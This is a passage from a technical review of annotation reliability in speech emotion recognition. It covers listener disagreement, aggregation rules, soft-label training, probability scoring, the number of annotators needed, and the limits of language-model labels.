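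BACE also divides each text's annotators into two groups, using one group's votes only to estimate the ceiling and the other's only to score the classifier. Otherwise, a chance imbalance in the votes could affect both the ceiling and the score. If people are evenly split between sad and neutral on a text, but three annotators happen to vote sad, sad and neutral, the estimated share of people who would choose "sad" is 67%. Scoring "sad" against the same three votes also gives 67%, even though new annotators would agree with it only half the time.

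Some disagreement comes from careless answers, so Inoshita also estimated how often each annotator answered without regard to the text and removed the disagreement this caused. With so few votes, this correction probably removes some real disagreement too. In one simulation based on GoEmotions, the estimated share of careless answers was 37.5%, when the true share was 21.2%. Using this correction with the raw vote shares, which already understate disagreement, gives a deliberately low estimate of the unavoidable error.

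Estimates of the share of the classifier's errors that were unavoidable ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the method. Inoshita treats the impossible figure above 100% as a sign that the method overestimated the unavoidable error. The share also depends on the classifier. It was smaller for GPT-4o-mini, a language model that made more errors in total but had the same amount of unavoidable error.

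Inoshita concluded that at least about 33% of the main classifier's error on GoEmotions was irreducible, a finding that held under the most cautious method and across a range of settings. This figure is a minimum, not a best estimate, and it applies only to these annotators, categories and instructions. It doesn't mean that a third of emotions are unknowable, and a model with other information about the writer might identify what the writer felt more accurately.

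The study used only text, so its 33% can't be applied to speech. Tone of voice may clarify ambiguous words, or it may conflict with them. To repeat the study on speech, researchers would need each listener's individual votes, linked by an anonymous ID for each listener. They would also need enough listeners per clip to form two groups, and each listener would need to have labelled many clips. They should also train the classifier on other people's labels, since Inoshita notes that the text classifiers may have been trained on labels from some of the same annotators.

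The main obstacle would be too few votes per clip. In the simulations, BACE could separate careless answers from small-sample bias only once each item had about 15 votes, nearly three times as many as MSP-Podcast has per clip. Giordano and colleagues also want future studies to keep listeners' identities and collect more judgements.

### Random errors and shared errors

A ceiling calculated from listeners' votes shows how closely a model can match those listeners. Whether a close match is desirable depends on the kind of mistakes the listeners make.

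Suppose listeners choose the wrong label for a random 20% of clips. Nothing in the sound predicts these mistakes, so a model with enough training data will learn to ignore them. It could then be right about every clip and still score only 80% against the listeners' labels. Now suppose the wrong 20% are all clips of quiet speakers whom listeners mistake for sad. The model can learn to make the same mistake from the sound, so it could score 100% against the labels while being right about only 80% of the clips.

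Reidsma and Carletta found both effects in the simulations mentioned earlier. They created 3,000 items with known correct labels, added errors, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the rest. They scored it twice, against the labels with errors and against the correct ones. When the errors were random, the network's real accuracy was higher than its measured accuracy. When the errors came from overusing one label, the measured accuracy could be higher than the real accuracy. This happened at kappas below about 0.55 if the items' features were very strongly related to the correct labels, and even at kappas above 0.8 if the relationship was weak.

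When listeners rate emotion on a scale, errors they share can make a worse model score higher. Suppose, as in an earlier section, that a rating is the sum of felt valence, an error that all listeners share and an individual error, and that these are unrelated and have variances of 1, 1 and 2. The reliability of one listener's rating is (1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5, because the shared error counts as a real difference between clips. A model that predicted felt valence perfectly would have a correlation of 0.5 with the ratings. A model that also reproduced the shared error would reach the ceiling of 0.71, although its correlation with felt valence would be 0.71 instead of 1. Researchers who chose between the two by their correlation with the ratings would choose the model that reproduces the shared error.

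Collecting more clips would not fix this, because the new labels would contain the same mistake. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument about people who compare chatbot answers, suggesting that their shared circumstances may push their judgements in the same direction. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) reports that language models cope well with random label errors but less well with the errors people actually make, which tend to be related to the text.

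Random errors in labels can also make models less accurate, particularly when data are scarce. *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions* reports that when the reliability of a measure fell from about 0.9 to 0.6, models predicting it from brain scans became about half as accurate on average. Spearman's formula predicts a smaller drop, of about 18% in the correlation or a third in the variation explained, so the noise probably also made the pattern harder to learn. Many clinical speech datasets have only a few hundred recordings, so models trained on them may have the same difficulty.

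There is some evidence that speech models learn to confuse the same emotions as the listeners who labelled their training data. In the Italian recordings, both listeners and models most often confused fear with sadness, joy with surprise, and disgust with sadness. Of listeners' ten most common confusions, models trained on the full set of listeners' votes shared 7.3 on average, compared with 6.6 for models trained on the emotions the actors intended. The difference is small, and Giordano and colleagues don't claim that it is statistically significant. Even the models trained without listeners' votes shared most of these confusions, probably mainly because these emotions sound alike when acted.

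Reidsma and Carletta suggest a test for systematic errors. A researcher takes only the clips on which two listeners disagreed and checks whether one listener's label helps to predict the other's. If it does, the disagreement has a pattern that a model could learn. The test can't detect cases where both listeners make the same mistake, because it leaves out clips on which they agree. To find those mistakes, researchers need evidence from another source, such as the speaker's own account.

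## How should a model be trained and scored when listeners disagree?

Some researchers treat disagreement among listeners as noise and average it out before training, while others keep it as information about how the speech sounds. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, describes these as attempts to "resolve" or "embrace" variation and argues for embracing it.

There are good reasons to average listeners' labels. In Emozionalmente, the acted Italian corpus discussed earlier, the plurality vote of five listeners matched the intended emotion 79.1% of the time, compared with 66.4% for single listeners, so pooling the votes removed many individual mistakes. People also contradict themselves when they label the same item twice, so a model trained on every vote learns from some lapses. Many systems also have to give a single answer.

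The case for keeping the votes starts with Plank's distinction between errors, such as slips of attention, and variation, where more than one answer is plausible. A single label hides variation. If all five listeners call one clip sad and three of five call another sad, both clips are labeled "sadness", although the second sounds less clearly sad.

When listeners choose an emotion other than the intended one, their choices also follow a pattern. The plurality label in Emozionalmente differed from the intended emotion for about 1,446 clips. According to Giordano and colleagues, 582 of these mismatches were between fear and sadness, joy and surprise, or disgust and sadness. These three pairs account for 40% of the mismatches, but would account for only 14% if mismatches were spread evenly over all 21 pairs. The votes therefore contain information about the sound that is lost when they are reduced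 to a single label. The pattern doesn't prove that each answer was reasonable, since an inattentive listener is also more likely to mistake fear for sadness than for joy.

### Majorities, pluralities and dropped clips

Under the majority rule, a clip gets a label only if more than half of its listeners chose that category. The plurality rule requires only that one category has more votes than any other. With five listeners, the rules work like this:

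| Votes | Majority rule | Plurality rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 sadness, 1 neutral, 1 contempt | Sadness | Sadness |
| 2 sadness, 1 neutral, 1 contempt, 1 anger | No label | Sadness |
| 2 sadness, 2 neutral, 1 contempt | No label | No label |

Researchers usually drop clips that have no label from both training and testing. Chou, Goncalves and colleagues (2024), in *Minority Views Matter*, counted the losses in four corpora, including MSP-IMPROV, a set of conversations between pairs of actors:

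| Corpus | Categories | Clips lost under the majority rule | Clips lost under the plurality rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP-Podcast | 8 | 47.8% | 18.6% |
| IEMOCAP | 9 | 31.4% | 25.3% |
| CREMA-D | 6 | 35.8% | 8.6% |
| MSP-IMPROV | 4 | 9.2% | 5.6% |

The majority rule discards even more clips, 89.2%, when it is applied to the longer list of secondary emotions in MSP-Podcast. Clips that stay in the data still lose the votes of listeners who disagreed with the label. Chou, Wu and colleagues found in *Embracing Ambiguity and Subjectivity Using the All-Inclusive Aggregation Rule* that the plurality rule keeps about 80% of the clips in a later release of MSP-Podcast but only about half of the votes.

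Dropping the clips that listeners disagree about wastes training data. If the test set also leaves them out, the score measures performance only on the easier clips. A clinic could not filter its patients' speech this way without playing each recording to several listeners to learn which ones they disagreed about.

In *Minority Views Matter*, the same models were tested on clips of different difficulty. The scores below are for models that learned from the vote distributions of all training clips. They are macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 score over the emotion categories:

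| Corpus | Clips with a majority | All clips with a plurality | Clips with a plurality but no majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP-Podcast | 0.199 | 0.174 | 0.138 |
| IEMOCAP | 0.390 | 0.383 | 0.266 |
| CREMA-D | 0.673 | 0.615 | 0.444 |
| MSP-IMPROV | 0.576 | 0.569 | 0.339 |

On MSP-Podcast, the same model scores 14% higher when tested only on clips with a majority label than when tested on all clips with a plurality label. Some of the gap may come from a different mix of emotions in the two test sets, since macro-F1 is sensitive to how rare each category is. But the score drops in all four corpora, and it drops steeply on the clips that only the plurality rule keeps.

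### The all-inclusive rule

To test models on every clip, Chou and colleagues allow a clip to have more than one correct answer. Under their all-inclusive rule, an emotion counts as present if its share of the votes exceeds 1 divided by the number of categories. They apply the same threshold to the model's probabilities and compare the two lists of emotions.

With four categories, the threshold is 25%. If two listeners choose anger, two choose sadness and one chooses neutral, anger and sadness (40% each) both count as correct and neutral (20%) does not. A model that gives anger and sadness 0.35 each, neutral 0.2 and happiness 0.1 is scored as fully correct on the clip, because only anger and sadness exceed the threshold.

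The threshold is meant to exclude emotions that hardly anyone heard, but whether it does depends on the number of categories. MSP-Podcast has eight, so the threshold is 12.5%. One vote out of five is 20%, so any emotion that a single listener chose counts as correct, even if they clicked it by accident.

Scores under this rule are not comparable with ordinary ones. In Chou and colleagues' results, models often score higher on the complete test set than on the reduced ones, although the paper states the opposite. The MSP-Podcast model in the table above scored 0.174 on clips with a plurality and 0.355 on the complete set. Allowing several correct answers changes the task, so the rise does not mean that ambiguous clips are easy. The fall in scores across the table is better evidence that dropping clips inflates scores, because the scoring rule stays the same there.

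Models seem to do best on the kind of clip they were trained on. Chou and colleagues also compared training sets, using 18 combinations of labelling task and training method. Training on all clips gave the best score in 14 of them when the test set was complete, but in only seven when the test set contained just clips with a majority. The extra training data does not fully explain this. When they cut every MSP-Podcast training set to 32,831 clips, the sample drawn from all clips still did best on the complete test set, scoring 0.387 compared with 0.366 for the sample of clips with a majority. On test clips with a majority, the sample drawn from all clips scored 0.227 and the sample of clips with a majority scored 0.237.

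### Training on the votes

Hard labels give each clip a single category, so a clip with tied votes has no obvious label. Soft labels, the vote distributions described earlier, let a model learn from those clips too.

In *Minority Views Matter*, soft labels beat hard labels in 17 of 18 comparisons on the complete test set. Chou and colleagues also report that models did much worse when trained on the same vote distributions with Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence instead of cross-entropy as the penalty. That result is hard to explain because, for a given clip, the two penalties differ only by a constant that depends on the votes and not on the model, so they should have the same effect on training. A difference in how the researchers implemented or scaled them is a more likely cause than anything about emotion. Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Top-tier Framework in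 Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction*, trained with KL divergence and did well.

Mitra, Romana and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers*, also trained on vote distributions from MSP-Podcast and got better results than earlier published systems. They did not train the same network on single labels for comparison, and they changed which layers of the speech model they used, so we can't attribute the improvement to the vote distributions alone.

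For most sad clips, Mitra and colleagues' model ranked neutral first and sadness second. Ordinary accuracy gives no credit for ranking the right emotion second, so they also counted an answer as correct if the label was among the model's top two or three guesses. They calculated accuracy separately for each speaker, averaged over emotions. In one podcast test set, their best model by this measure was more than 75% accurate for only 4.7% of speakers with one guess. The figure rose to 22.7% with two guesses and 36.7% with three.

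But extra guesses raise any model's score. With six emotions to choose from, two random guesses would include the right one a third of the time, and three would include it half the time. The measure is useful for finding near misses, but if a system that flags people for sadness counted "neutral, or possibly sad" as a detection, it would also flag many people who sound neutral.

### The Interspeech 2025 challenge

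The best recent scores on natural speech come from a public competition that attracted 93 research teams, described in *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025). Teams trained models on MSP-Podcast and submitted predictions for clips whose labels the organisers kept secret. One task was to name the emotion, with 400 test clips for each of eight categories. The other was to predict valence, arousal and dominance.

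*MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025) won the first task with a system that combined 14 models, most of which used automatic transcripts as well as sound. It classified 43.2% of the test clips correctly, with a macro-F1 of 0.432. The best team in an earlier contest with eight emotions reached a macro-F1 of about 0.35.

The winning team trained on vote distributions, which let it use about 20,000 clips whose listeners reached no consensus. When the team replaced the distributions with single labels, the average macro-F1 of four of its models fell from 0.421 to 0.389 on its own test data. This was the largest drop from any change it tried, but the effect varied widely between models. One fell only from 0.434 to 0.431, while another fell from 0.403 to 0.353. The switch to single labels may also have removed the clips without a consensus, in which case the drop reflects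 both the change in labels and the loss of those clips.

Feng and colleagues, whose team finished in the top three, used the same approach. In their training set, 15,932 clips (about 19%) had no agreed label.

These clips mattered less for the scales. *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge*, by Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues, describes the system that won the second task, with an average concordance of 0.608 compared with 0.580 for the organisers' baseline. The team credits part of its success to training on clips labelled "other" or "no agreement". But when they removed such clips from the original training set, the average on their validation data barely changed, going from 0.6588 to 0.6579. This makes sense, because listeners who can't agree whether a clip is angry or contemptuous may still agree that it is negative,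 and its average valence is usable even without an agreed category.

The contest shows that training on ambiguous clips can help a model label clear ones. Every clip in the test set had a consensus label, so the contest did not test how well the winning systems handle ambiguous speech, which makes up nearly a fifth of the corpus and would be part of any real stream of phone calls.

### Scoring probabilities

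Accuracy looks only at a model's top answer. To find out whether its probabilities match the votes, researchers use measures such as KL divergence and the Brier score. If p is a category's share of the votes and q is the probability the model gives it, then

KL divergence = sum over categories of p × ln(p ÷ q)

Brier score = sum over categories of (q − p)²

Both are zero when the probabilities equal the vote shares, and lower is better. Suppose three listeners call a clip sad and two call it neutral, and a model gives sadness 0.9 and neutral 0.1. The Brier score is (0.9 − 0.6)² + (0.1 − 0.4)² = 0.18. The table compares this model with two others:

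| Model's probabilities | KL divergence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness 0.55, neutral 0.35, anger 0.10 | 0.106 | 0.015 |
| Sadness 0.90, neutral 0.10 | 0.311 | 0.180 |
| Sadness 0.99, neutral 0.01 | 1.175 | 0.304 |

All three models predict "sadness", so they have the same accuracy. KL divergence penalizes a model especially heavily for giving almost no probability to a category that a listener chose. It has no upper limit, while the Brier score can't exceed 2.

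Giordano and colleagues used these measures to compare three kinds of training label on Emozionalmente. They trained small classifiers on top of three existing speech models, which they left unchanged. The figures below average nine such classifiers on 1,380 test clips, and accuracy is the average over the seven categories:

| Training label | Accuracy against the plurality label | KL divergence | Brier score |
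|---|---|---|---|
| Intended emotion | 73.9% | 1.667 | 0.272 |
| Plurality label | 73.1% | 1.223 | 0.236 |
| Vote distribution | 73.6% | 0.510 | 0.162 |

Training on the distribution of listeners' votes instead of the plurality label made almost no difference to the model's top answer, but it cut KL divergence by more than half. The reduction was larger when listeners were divided. KL divergence fell from 2.121 to 0.671 for ties and from 2.415 to 0.696 for clips whose winning label had only two votes.

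Part of this advantage may come from how Giordano and colleagues chose which version of each classifier to keep. For classifiers trained on single labels, they kept the version with the highest validation accuracy, and for those trained on votes, the version whose probabilities best fitted the validation votes. Choosing by accuracy does not penalize even severe overconfidence, so a fairer test would use the same criterion for both kinds.

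Good probabilities matter when the next step in screening uses them directly. The depression study by Lasse Hansen and colleagues, for example, compared patients and controls on their estimated probability of sounding sad. If a model gave 0.99 to every clip that a narrow majority of listeners called sad, these estimates would jump between extremes, even if the model's top answers were as accurate as possible.

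### What happens when agreement is weak

The Emozionalmente votes also show how much less a plurality label means when listeners are divided:

| Votes for the leading category | Clips | Plurality label matches the intended emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 1,792 | 100% |
| Four | 1,909 | 87.0% |
| Three | 2,070 | 66.3% |
| Two, without a tie | 416 | 48.1% |
| Tie for first place | 715 | 60.3% |

It is surprising that the label matched the intended emotion for every unanimous clip. When four of the five listeners agreed, the label differed from the intended emotion for 13% of clips, so one would expect all five to agree on an unintended emotion at least a few times. The way the corpus was put together may have removed such clips. The perfect match therefore does not show that unanimous listeners are always right about what a speaker means to express.

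Models trained on plurality labels showed a similar pattern, matching the label for 92.3% of unanimous test clips, 48.4% of ties and 44.0% of clips whose winning label had only two votes.

We can learn little about the models from the figure for ties, because Giordano and colleagues didn't drop ties but gave each one to whichever leading category came first in a fixed list. With five votes, a tie nearly always means two votes each for two categories and one for a third. A model that always chose one of the two leading categories, but ignored the list, would be right half the time. So 48.4% is close to what a very good model of listeners would score. This also explains why models trained on votes were slightly less accurate on ties even though they fit the votes far better.

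### Five votes are only a sample

Even a full vote distribution reflects only five listeners, and another five might have voted differently. Suppose 60% of all possible listeners would call a clip sad and 40% would call it neutral. Only 35% of five-person panels would split three to two for sad. In 32% of panels, most listeners would choose neutral, so the plurality label would change.

A perfect model would therefore still get a poor score on some clips. If it gave sadness 0.6 and neutral 0.4, its Brier score against a random panel of five would average 0.096 instead of zero. In general, for independent listeners,

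average Brier score of a perfect model = chance that two listeners disagree ÷ number of votes

In Emozionalmente, two listeners disagreed on 43% to 46% of clips, so even a perfect model would have an error of about 0.09. The small panels may therefore account for more than half of the 0.162 error of the models trained on votes. Subtracting 0.09 leaves an error of about 0.07 for these models and 0.15 for those trained on plurality labels. This suggests that training on votes removed about half of the error that a better model could have avoided, but the estimate is rough, and Giordano and colleagues caution that such a subtraction does not isolate a model's own error.

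Feng and colleagues tried to keep their model from fitting the five votes per clip too closely. During training, they randomly left out 20% of the votes, taking them from the common emotions, so the vote distribution for the same clip varied slightly. Macro-F1 barely rose, from 0.401 to 0.403, but precision on rare emotions improved from 0.301 to 0.321.

### Predicting individual listeners

A vote distribution shows how many listeners heard sadness but not which ones. If some listeners regularly rate speech as more negative or more excited than others do, researchers can train a model to estimate each listener's habits.

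*More Similar than Dissimilar* trains one network on MSP-Podcast with a separate output for each of 1,998 listeners, all of whom had rated at least 30 clips. The outputs share most of the network, so the model can learn what the listeners have in common from everyone's ratings and needs each person's ratings only to learn how that person differs.

On new podcast clips, averaging the predictions for the listeners who had rated each clip gave a concordance of 0.658 with their average arousal rating. A model trained directly on average ratings reached 0.599, and averaging the predictions for all 1,998 listeners gave 0.588. The advantage came from knowing who had rated each clip, so it isn't available for clips that nobody has rated.

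The researchers then applied the model to people it had never seen. For each new listener, they checked which of the 1,998 outputs best predicted the ratings that person had already given, and used that output for the rest. The table gives the average concordance with each new listener's own ratings:

| | Most similar listener | Random listener | Average of all 1,998 | Model of average ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
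| MSP-IMPROV, arousal | 0.415 | 0.287 | 0.369 | 0.320 |
| MSP-IMPROV, valence | 0.329 | 0.235 | 0.333 | 0.290 |
| MuSE, arousal | 0.367 | 0.211 | 0.293 | 0.258 |
| MuSE, valence | 0.458 | 0.283 | 0.446 | 0.391 |

Matching helped most with arousal. For valence, averaging all 1,998 outputs did about as well as matching. Further training on the new datasets also gave an ordinary model a higher score for valence on MSP-IMPROV (0.397) and IEMOCAP, perhaps because it memorised which words went with which emotions in repeated scenes.

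For arousal on MuSE, the matched output predicted a listener's ratings slightly better than the true average of everyone's ratings of the same clip (concordance of 0.367 versus 0.352). Concordance penalises differences in how people use a scale, so an output taken from someone with similar rating habits can score higher than an average across people with different habits.

About 15 to 20 ratings from a new listener were usually enough to find a good match. If a clinic had reason to trust one experienced clinician's ratings more than a crowd's, it could use this method to imitate that clinician from a small number of ratings, but the model would copy the clinician's mistakes as well as their skill.

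## Can more listeners, experts or machine labels make the labels more reliable?

Adding listeners makes labels more reliable, but each extra listener helps less than the one before, and adding more cannot correct a mistake they all make. Expertise and training have helped less than one might expect. Language and audio models can label speech cheaply and consistently, but their labels can still be wrong.

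### More listeners

The formula given earlier for the reliability of an average is called the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability of an average = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

If one listener's reliability (r) is 0.30, the mean of five ratings (k = 5) has a reliability of 1.5 ÷ 2.2 = 0.68, and the mean of ten has 3.0 ÷ 3.7 = 0.81.

To see why, suppose one listener's ratings have a variance of 1, with 0.30 from real differences between clips and 0.70 from error. Averaging ten ratings leaves the 0.30 unchanged but cuts the error to 0.07, so real differences account for 81% of the new total of 0.37.

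The formula assumes that all listeners are equally reliable and that their errors are unrelated. A project that runs out of careful listeners and hires careless ones will gain less than the formula predicts. The value of r also has to come from clips similar to those being labeled. In MSP-Podcast, one listener's reliability for valence was about 0.51 across the corpus but 0.23 in the test set that researchers collected without searching for emotional clips. By the formula, averaging five listeners' ratings gives a reliability of 0.84 across the corpus but only 0.60 in that test set, where it would take about 18 listeners to reach 0.84.

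The "real differences" in this calculation include any bias that listeners share. Suppose that of the 0.30, only 0.20 comes from what speakers felt and 0.10 comes from a shared error, such as hearing quiet voices as sad:

| Listeners | Reliability of the average | Correlation with felt valence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

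With more listeners, reliability approaches 1, but the correlation with felt valence can never exceed 0.82.

Listeners' errors are correlated in real recordings too. In the acted Italian clips studied by Giordano and colleagues, single listeners were right 66.4% of the time, and the most common answer among five listeners was right 79.1% of the time. That second figure would have been about 92% if all the clips had been equally hard and wrong answers had been spread at random over the other six categories. It was lower because some clips misled many listeners, often towards the same wrong answer.

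### More clips or more votes per clip?

A team collecting 1,000 votes could label 1,000 clips once each or 100 clips ten times each. Labeling 1,000 clips gives a more precise estimate of how often a model matches a listener. In the earlier example, the model matches 90% of listeners on easy clips and 60% on hard ones. Its measured accuracy would typically be off by 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 clips and by 2.0 points with 100, because a smaller sample is more likely to contain too many easy or hard clips.

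One vote per clip can't show whether everyone hears the clip as sad or only 60% of people do. Testing a model's probabilities against listeners' votes therefore requires several votes per clip.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, used simulations to study this trade-off. They based them on datasets in which people had judged comments, chatbot conversations and tweets. One simulated model answered exactly as people do, and another gave answers distorted by noise. The researchers looked for the smallest number of votes that could reliably tell the two apart. The table shows the best number of votes per item at that budget, for simulated data in which one category was more common than the others:

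| Categories | Scored on the plurality label | Scored on the vote distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 80 |
| 3 | 2 | 100 |
| 4 | 4 | 120 |
| 5 | 10 | 100 |
| 12 | 80 | 240 |

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, summarise the work as favouring more items for majority-vote accuracy and more raters, often more than ten per item, for capturing the range of opinion. The table suggests that the advice on majority-vote accuracy depends on the number of categories. With five categories, scoring on the plurality label already worked best with ten votes per item, and many emotion corpora have more than five categories.

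The larger numbers of votes per item in the table are not sensible for a speech test. The budget in the bottom right cell was 250 votes, so 240 votes per item means a test set of one item. One item can be enough in the simulation because the worse model is distorted in much the same way on every item. A real speech model may fail only on older speakers or noisy phone lines, and a test on a handful of clips would miss that. The simulated models also gave one answer for every human vote, whereas a speech model usually gives a single set of probabilities. Even within the simulations, whether many votes per item worked best depended on the statistical test. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence intervals instead, ten votes or fewer were best for comparing vote distributions.

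Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that, for ratings on a scale, a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item to separate two similar models by their average error. When they instead counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average, adding items helped more than adding raters. They treated all ratings as independent, but in speech corpora one strict listener may rate hundreds of clips, so speech tests could need more raters.

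Training data may need fewer votes per clip than test data. Homan and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Lin, Mausam and Weld which suggests that, for training, it is better to label more items once than to relabel the same ones. A speech project could therefore collect a few votes on most of its clips and 10 or 20 on each clip in a smaller test set that still covers many speakers. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which studies how polarised annotators are, found little improvement beyond about 20 annotators per item.

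Researchers could also assign more annotators to items that are likely to divide opinion and fewer to clear ones, as *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests. The paper's models predicted disagreement moderately well, but they often underestimated it on items where people took opposite sides. A project that relied on such predictions would assign too few annotators to some of the clips that need them most.

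### Experts, training and clearer instructions

The psychology experts who rated synthetic voices for Schuhmann and colleagues (2025) barely agreed, possibly because the voices were artificial. *VoiceNet* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of real people. Three psychology experts judged whether a given emotion, from the same list of 40, was present in a clip. Across nearly 8,000 judgements, agreement was still low, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.086. If kappa is treated as the reliability of one expert, the average of three experts would have a reliability of 0.22, and it would take more than 40 experts to reach 0.8.

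Detailed written definitions did not help either. In a second part of the study, eight annotators judged qualities such as speaking rate, vocal tension and breathiness, nearly all of which had a written scale with seven levels. Four annotators with psychology degrees gave 95% of the ratings. Agreement was slightly below chance (kappa = −0.022), and kappa was no higher than 0.085 for any quality.

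The format of the question may partly explain the low kappa. The annotators said whether a clip matched one particular level instead of choosing a level themselves. Two people who would have rated a voice 4 and 5 out of 6 nearly agree, but they give opposite answers when asked whether it is a 5. The low kappa therefore doesn't prove that experts can't hear how fast someone is speaking.

Researchers tested training more directly in *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus*, which covers 27,854 clips of acted Thai speech. They tried out two versions of their instructions and entry test on 350 clips each before settling on a third:

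| | Applicants who passed | Krippendorff's alpha | Majority label matched the assigned emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written descriptions of emotions | 40% | 0.379 | 54.9% |
| Added sound examples and harder questions | 24% | 0.397 | 60.0% |
| Kept the examples, dropped the harder questions | 56% | 0.413 | 59.2% |

Sound examples may have helped a little, but the differences are small and the pilots used few clips. Agreement was highest with the test that the most people passed, so stricter screening does not seem to have been the main cause of the differences.

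Training can also raise agreement without making labels more accurate. Showing MSP-Podcast's student labellers their colleagues' answers corrects careless mistakes, but it could also teach students who understood a speaker correctly to answer like the others.

Experts and trainees don't always agree with each other either. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), people looked for evaluative language, such as expressions of feeling or judgement, in texts. Their highest alpha was 0.38, for deciding whether a text was evaluative at all, and it was 0.30 between a senior researcher and linguists in training.

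### A simpler task

The Vietnamese corpus with a kappa of 0.857 shows how much agreement depends on the task. In *Human-Guided Reasoning with Large Language Models for Vietnamese Speech Emotion Recognition*, three annotators labelled 2,764 clips from films, entertainment programmes and interviews as calm, angry or panic. Each category made up about a third of the corpus, so a kappa of 0.857 means that two annotators chose the same label for about 91% of clips.

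The guidelines described the categories partly by sound, with calm speech stable in pitch, angry speech louder and higher, and panicked speech highly variable in pitch, energy and speed. Annotators who follow the same acoustic rules should agree more, whether or not the rules correctly identify the speaker's emotion. The team also reconsidered clips that annotators disagreed about and "refined or removed" ambiguous ones. If the team calculated kappa afterwards, the figure partly reflects the removal of difficult clips.

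Three categories may be enough for the researchers' intended use, which includes detecting emergencies in calls to a health service. They would be much less useful for detecting depression. The annotators could not choose sadness, so they would probably label a flat, quiet voice as calm, and all three annotators might agree on that label.

### Removing the clips that listeners disagree about

After collecting the labels, the Thai corpus researchers raised agreement by removing the clips that listeners disagreed on most. They gave each clip an agreement score, which is the leading emotion's share of the votes, or zero if there was a tie. A listener who ticked two emotions gave half a vote to each. Removing every clip that scored below 0.71 raised alpha from 0.413 to 0.692, above their target of 0.667, the usual minimum. They "strongly recommend" that other users apply the same filter.

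The filter removes almost half the corpus, leaving 14,182 clips. Most clips had only three listeners. When each of the three chose one emotion, they all had to agree for the clip to stay, because two votes out of three is 0.67, just below the cutoff.

Filtering by agreement raises alpha even if the labels are worthless. Suppose three listeners ignore the recordings and pick one of five emotions at random. They will all pick the same one for about 4% of clips, and a researcher who keeps only those clips will get an alpha of 1. Alpha after filtering therefore does not predict how well new listeners would agree. Researchers could estimate that by using some of the votes to choose clips and the rest to calculate agreement.

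The Thai votes were clearly better than random. The majority label matched the emotion assigned to the actor for 59.2% of all clips and 77.2% of the clips that remained. Part of this rise probably comes from removing tied clips, which have no majority label to match.

Filtering also changes what a test score means. Listeners agreed less about scripted speech performed at low intensity (alpha of 0.315) than at high intensity (0.454), so the filter probably removes more of the mild speech. The researchers note that mild expressions may be closer to real life. Their baseline models, trained and tested on filtered studio recordings, labelled 59.8% of clips correctly. If such a model were right about 35% of the removed clips, its accuracy on the whole corpus would be about 48%.

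### Labels from language and audio models

A model can label millions of clips, and with its randomness turned off it will usually give the same clip the same label each time. In that sense, its labels are almost perfectly reliable. But this consistency doesn't show how well they match people's labels, and most of the evidence on this comes from text.

In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four language models label 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times each, then compared the spread of the models' answers with the spread of human votes. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), the gaps ranged from 0.45 to 0.59. A much smaller model trained on human labels from the same dataset scored 0.30. Each comment had only three to five human votes, so chance accounts for some of the gap, but it can't explain why the smaller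 model did so much better.

The models were also poor at predicting which comments people would disagree about. They did best on emotions that writers tend to name openly, such as gratitude and love. Three of the four models labelled comments as negative too often and as neutral too rarely. In a screening system, that error could make ordinary speech look like distress. On a second dataset, the models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.49 to 0.67 for valence but only 0.19 to 0.34 for arousal.

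Machine labels can agree more closely with human labels on other tasks. In *What About Emotions?* (2025), models labelled emotions in app reviews and agreed with human annotators at kappas of 0.56 to 0.62.

Models that process audio can still rely too much on words. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google has since replaced with newer models. It labeled 32% of angry clips neutral when given only the sound. Adding the transcript raised this to 46%, apparently because the words were unemotional. A model could make the same mistake with a patient who says "I'm fine" in a distressed voice.

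An audio model in *VoiceNet* matched the experts' majority label better than the experts matched each other. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the scores for "present" and "absent", was 0.702, compared with 0.572 for one expert against the others. Schuhmann and colleagues say this is not evidence that the model perceives emotion better than people do. Majority labels are easier to match than one person's, and the researchers set the model's cutoffs using the same labels they tested it on.

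Another model, trained on synthetic voices, had helped to choose the clips. When it predicted an emotion, the experts' majority heard that emotion 79% of the time. But the majority also heard 35% to 38% of the emotions that the model had ranked lowest or that were opposites of its prediction. Because the experts agreed so little, it is hard to tell how many of these mismatches were the model's errors.

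People can check machine labels, but they may not keep many. For *SEER* (2025), GPT-4.1 labelled the text of 1,494 sentences from MSP-Podcast, and 215 remained after filtering and a check by two trained students. A rejected label may reflect an ambiguous sentence rather than a mistake. A test set built this way contains mainly clear cases, which is the same limitation as in the filtered Thai corpus.

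### Why agreement between models is not validity

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared machine labels with writers' accounts of their own emotions. The study used 729 social media posts from 123 people in the United States, who marked the emotions they had expressed. Five language models and six other people then labelled each post. Three of those people shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed from the writer on at least two of these.

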